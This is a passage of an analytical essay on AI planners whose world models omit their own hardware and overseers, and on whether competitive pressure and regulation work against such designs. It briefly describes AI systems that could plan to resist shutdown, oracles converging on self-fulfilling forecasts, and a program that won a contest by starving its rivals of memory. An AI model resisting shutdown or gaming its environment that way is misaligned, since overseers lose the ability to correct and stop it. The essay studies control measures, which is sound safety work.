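Whether the combined planner models itself depends on the combined information in its parts. Suppose an inventory tool records that server 7 runs a program called "coordinator", while a scheduling tool records that all upgrade commands come from the coordinator. Neither record alone shows that restarting server 7 will stop the upgrades, but the two together do. A fixed program that passes messages between the tools will not make that inference, but a general AI agent in its place probably would, so splitting the information between tools gives little protection if such an agent connects them.

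Tools can also restore an influence that each of them leaves out. Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its answer, but takes the other's published answer into account. To put numbers on this, suppose that the price of renting a machine rises when people expect it to, because they book early:

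price = 60 + 0.4 × average published forecast.

A single oracle that ignores its own influence forecasts 60. People see the forecast and the price turns out to be 84, so the oracle was wrong, but it was not steering the market. Now suppose there are two oracles, A and B. A forecasts 60 + 0.4 × B's forecast, and B forecasts 60 + 0.4 × A's. If they keep adjusting to each other, both settle on 100, and the price is then 100. Together they have found the self-fulfilling forecast, although neither represents the effect of its own forecast. In this example there is only one such forecast. In a market that could either panic or stay calm, the oracles might settle on a self-fulfilling forecast of panic, even though nobody chose that outcome.

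Selection can produce similar results without any modelling. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* recalled a program that learned to win a contest by claiming so much memory that its competitors on the same machine ran out. The program had no information about its competitors. Developers who keep whichever combination of tools finishes the most jobs could likewise end up with a combination that is hard to switch off.

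Designers can reduce this risk by scoring each tool on one task at a time, so that it gains nothing from influencing later tasks. Rubi and Johannes call this property myopia and think an oracle quite likely needs it to be safe. They find it plausible that many ordinary training methods produce myopia, but they do not know how to make it more likely. Myopia also applies only to the individual tools, so whoever combines their results still has to think about the whole project, including which machines it depends on and who can stop it. An AI system that took over this role would need the same knowledge.

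## Whether competition selects against self-omitting planners

Isolating a planner's hardware, cleaning its records and dividing its work among narrow tools all take effort, and some of these measures make the work slower or worse. A developer may think the added safety is worth it, but that choice is harder to keep up if rivals save themselves the trouble. The argument that competition will push developers away from self-omitting planners has four premises:

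1. Datacenter operations, machine learning engineering, cybersecurity and alignment research require knowledge that a self-omitting planner lacks.
2. A planner without that knowledge therefore does this work worse.
3. Developers use their most capable systems on this work first.
4. Developers who accept the loss of performance fall behind those who don't.

The evidence so far only partly supports the claims about knowledge and performance. All four kinds of work require understanding computers or machine learning, so a planner that omits those subjects can do very little of the work. A planner that omits only its own machine loses much less, because designers can often tell it about a deadline or a forbidden server without giving the reason. Even a small loss could matter, though, if it affected the work that determines which developer leads.

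### Two kinds of competitiveness

Hubinger divided the question of whether a safe design can compete into two. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could produce the system this way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. He considered doing nothing as unacceptable as building something unsafe, because doing nothing leaves everyone else's AI development unchanged.

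The effort an omission takes doesn't determine how much it hurts the planner's work. Removing a subject can take little compute, as the filter in *Deep Ignorance* did, but a planner with no knowledge of machine learning couldn't diagnose a failing training run. With instance omission, the planner might do nearly every job as well as a rival's planner, but staff would have to keep traces of it out of the logs and code it reads for as long as it worked.

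What a developer can afford depends on its lead and on whether the cost is paid once or continuously. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If building the omission takes two months, it keeps a lead of one month. If the omission instead makes all its later progress 20% slower, the rival catches up after

3 / 0.2 = 15 months,

and if the omission halves the developer's speed, the rival needs only six.

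### Gwern's argument about tools and agents

An older argument about competition concerns a different restriction. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs both economically and in intelligence. A tool AI works out what to do and shows the answer to a person, who decides whether to act on it, while an agent AI acts on the answer itself.

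The economic argument is partly about speed, because human steps limit how fast a whole job can go. People can also make the results worse. In chess contests where humans teamed up with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Gwern adds that customers want results more than advice, since a driver with good directions still has to do the driving. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise explains that AI laboratories are trying to build agents because their users want them.

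This counts against dividing a job among narrow tools with people in between, but not against a self-omitting planner that acts without waiting for approval.

Gwern's argument about intelligence comes closer. He argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own data, decide how long to compute and adjust how it trains. Suppose a program has to find a material's melting point to within one degree in a range of 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether a sample melted. It needs about a thousand tests if it picks temperatures at random, but only ten if it always tests the middle of the remaining range. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games, and became better than any human only after it played against itself.

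Gwern's list of useful actions includes designing and tuning AI systems, which is machine learning engineering. A developer whose agents do this well gets better agents, so the advantage compounds. Gwern also denies that there is a hard boundary between a program and its surroundings, and claims that "the more layers that the algorithm can model & control, the more it can do". If so, forbidding a planner to model its own layers limits what it can do.

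Most of Gwern's examples, however, involve control without self-knowledge. A network that looks more closely at one corner of an image does not have to represent the processor it runs on, and neither does the program that tests melting points. The examples are good evidence that choosing actions helps a system learn, but they don't show how much it helps the system to know about itself.

Gwern offers a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, because an agent can always decide not to act. One could similarly argue that a planner with a full world model can ignore whatever it doesn't need. But Gwern's proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is pointless, and a planner with a larger world model would likewise need enough data to learn what to ignore. The argument is also weaker when applied to competition, because some of the plans that a full model makes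 possible are plans for resisting shutdown, as in the reservoir example. Customers don't pay for those plans, even though they raise the planner's own score.

*Tools want to become agents* identifies a benefit that depends more directly on self-knowledge. In the paper's example, a tool AI has to find the best plan within its controller's resources. The AI may itself be the most effective of those resources, so the best plans will use it. A self-omitting planner cannot assign itself a task. Designers could partly make up for this by adding an unnamed assistant to the world model, with a stated speed and price, and having ordinary software pass the assistant's tasks to the planner. The plan would then be worse only if the description of the assistant was too crude.

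Gwern's essay lists Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* as the opposing view. Drexler expected narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency. Developers have mostly chosen agents, as Gwern expected, and their own research is among the clearest examples.

### Where developers use their best systems

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI has gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to an October Infobae report on the company's securities filing. This figure doesn't measure how useful the code was or how much direction the engineers gave, and it covers all of the company's software, only some of which trains or runs AI models.

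According to the same filing, the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Research has not necessarily sped up by the same factor. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, considers an extreme case in which coding took half of everyone's time and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, output could then only double. The actual increase is far larger, so either the other work became faster too or engineers now produce a lot of code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing. Another remark in the discussion, that a team can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often, fits the second explanation.

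Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This estimate is more relevant to the argument because it concerns AI research. But Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work like their own. The steep rise is probably more informative than the level, if the models rated both months the same way.

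These shares show heavy use rather than first use. METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, provides better evidence of first use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the systems behind the company's faster progress were models it had not released. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Their estimate deserves little weight because people are poor judges of their own productivity. The more relevant point is that Anthropic's staff were using these models for AI research before any customer could.

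OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents, which by October could watch over a training run without human help 79% of the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The claim that developers use their best systems first for machine learning engineering therefore looks well supported. It is less certain for the other three kinds of work. Google uses AlphaEvolve to design chips, and laboratories use their newest models to test their own security, but that doesn't establish that this work gets the best models first.

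None of these figures separates an AI system's work on itself from its work on AI systems in general. A developer could put its best model on AI research first and still lose almost nothing when the model omits its own hardware.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The disadvantage from a weaker planner depends on how much planners contribute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

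The estimate is based partly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

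METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. It also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year. However, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explaining that it changed its mind about several bottlenecks as more data came in. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so progress on vaguer work could be slower. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

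METR's other measure, the *time horizon*, follows publicly available models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025, now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and is doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and the model still fails half of those at that length, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unsupervised for 27 hours at whatever a laboratory needs.

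The trend in METR's time horizons is more dependable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's estimates of human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another.

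Models do much worse when the work requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam also objects that METR's time horizon chart misrepresents real work. Naam compares it with OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would suggest.

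METR's original tasks may also be a poor way to compare planners, because a planner has little need to represent itself in them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real jobs. None of them involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. A planner that omits itself could score as well on them as a rival and still do worse in a laboratory, where its own reasoning uses up the research budget and a careless restart can end the job.

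### How a loss compounds

If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. Take one developer whose capability doubles every 3.6 months and another whose capability doubles every 7.2 months, and suppose that they start level. After a year, the faster developer's capability has grown by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.1,

and the slower one's by a factor of

2^(12/7.2) ≈ 3.2.

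The faster developer is then about 3.2 times ahead, and after another year about 10 times ahead.

METR measured the doubling time of 3.6 months for AI models in general, but the 7.2 months is an assumption. Nobody has measured how much a planner's self-omission would slow AI research, and nothing suggests that it would halve a developer's speed. The assumed figure is close to the seven-month doubling time that METR used to report. *METR Time Horizons* describes a rise in growth from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

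METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a rough idea of how severe it would be to halve the rate of progress. If the company's old rate is set at 1, its present rate is 2. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, 40% below the present rate. Halving the rate would therefore be worse than losing all the extra progress that METR attributes to AI. A self-omitting planner that still provided half of AI's contribution would leave the rate at 1.6, a loss of 20%.

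| Loss in the rate of progress | Capability doubles every | Rival's lead after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 20% (half of AI's contribution lost) | 4.5 months | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 40% (all of it lost) | 6 months | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 50% | 7.2 months | 3.2 times | 10.1 times |

The two middle rows are only as reliable as METR's guess. If Anthropic is progressing at three times its old rate, losing AI's contribution would mean a loss of 53%, slightly more than half. AI also helped somewhat during the earlier period, so giving up AI altogether would mean a larger loss than the table implies. A model with three times the time horizon is also not necessarily three times as valuable.

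A loss compounds only if it slows the research that produces the next system. Suppose a developer sells self-omitting planners that are always 20% less capable than a rival's product, but uses unrestricted models for its own research and improves as fast as the rival. It then stays

3.6 × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 1.2 months

behind, this year and every year after.

A lag that would otherwise stay constant can grow if customers move to the better product, because its developer can spend the revenue on more computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes this as a flywheel. The revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about 8-fold in 2026. In a market growing this fast, a company that loses share can still have far more to spend than it had the year before, but its rivals will have even more.

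Copying weakens competitive selection against self-omitting planners, because a developer that falls behind can adopt its rivals' methods. Anthropic evidently worries about being copied. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Copying would help a developer of self-omitting planners less if its rivals' methods depended on agents that model themselves.

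### Valuable work outside computing

Much valuable work does not involve the machine that plans it. A system that found effective drugs or designed better bridges would be worth a lot even if it could not repair a training run. In much of this work, other steps also take longer than the AI's planning. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, including one year of planning by AI. A planner working at 80% of the speed would take 1.25 years, making the whole project 2.5% longer. Gwern used the same reasoning to argue for removing slow humans, and here it implies that a slightly worse planner would hardly matter.

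Mathematics seems an even better fit, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it or, if an AI did, on where that AI runs. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

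But Claude is a general model that also writes Anthropic's software and helps to run its research. A developer that already has such a model can use it for mathematics at little extra cost, but would have to train a self-omitting planner separately. Skills in mathematics and programming may also support each other. Lean is a programming language, and a model that had never learned about computers would have to treat it as pure notation. Reinforcement learning works well in both fields because a program can check the answers. The same method could train a self-omitting planner, since a planner can pass these checks without knowing anything about itself. So far, though, the most striking success in a field that suits self-omitting planners came from a system that doesn't omit itself.

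A developer can also use different systems for different work. It might keep a general model for machine learning engineering, under close supervision, and offer self-omitting planners to chemists and civil engineers. Competition in AI research would then have no direct effect on those planners. This would make AI safer in chemistry, but it would not make the systems that improve AI any safer, and those are likely to be the most capable and to have the most information about how developers run and correct them.

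Customers sometimes accept a system that isn't the most capable in every respect. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after deliberately giving up some of its hacking ability. A hospital or bank might likewise accept a slightly worse planner if that planner could not form plans about its own shutdown. Nobody sells such a planner, so it is unknown whether many customers would accept one.

### When developers accept delay

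Laboratories sometimes slow down voluntarily. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI had already paid to train it. The delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Anthropic has slowed down at an earlier stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI models more capable.

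This wait applies to the use of AI that gives a developer a compounding advantage, and it recurs with every model, so it is closer to a permanent handicap than a single postponement would be. The handicap is small, however. Even if all research stopped for those 14 days, a rival whose capability doubles every 3.6 months would get only about 9% ahead, and Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the six-week training delay in December 2026 and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

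These cases show that competition does not make every sacrifice impossible. They are weaker evidence that a developer would accept self-omission in its own research, because a company can end a delay whenever a rival gets too close. A developer that had built its research around self-omitting planners would have to replace them quickly before it could catch up.

### Rules that bind every developer

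A rule that applies to every company can remove a disadvantage that no single company would accept. In the example of the two developers, one gains a lead of 3.2 times only because it doubles its capability every 3.6 months while the other takes 7.2. If a law held both to 7.2 months, neither would gain on the other.

On 12 September, Amodei asked AI developers to slow down improvements to their models' abilities, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. In November, Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier laboratories, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to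 wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for established companies shaping the rules to suit themselves, usually at the expense of newcomers. The plan covers only frontier laboratories, so it would spare most small companies, but a company trying to become a frontier laboratory would face costs that Anthropic did not have when it started. A requirement to use self-omitting planners could have a similar effect. Companies that had already built strong general models could keep what they had learned from them, while newcomers would have to start with self-omitting planners.

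National rules also don't apply to foreign rivals. If such rules slowed American developers' progress by 20% but not Chinese developers', the calculation for two companies would apply to the two countries.

Inspectors would find self-omission harder to verify than a delay. To verify a delay, they can check whether a company used a model before a certain date. To verify an omission, they would have to examine the training data, the records the planner reads, the network it runs on, and perhaps what the model represents internally. Evaluators and companies can disagree even about simpler thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

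Amodei's outline neither requires nor rewards self-omission. A waiting period could be designed to reward it, for example by letting a planner start work on the next model immediately if inspectors had confirmed that its world model left out its own hardware, code and overseers. A developer would then weigh the drawbacks of the omission against a wait of 60 to 90 days, and competition would favour the self-omitting planner if those drawbacks were small.
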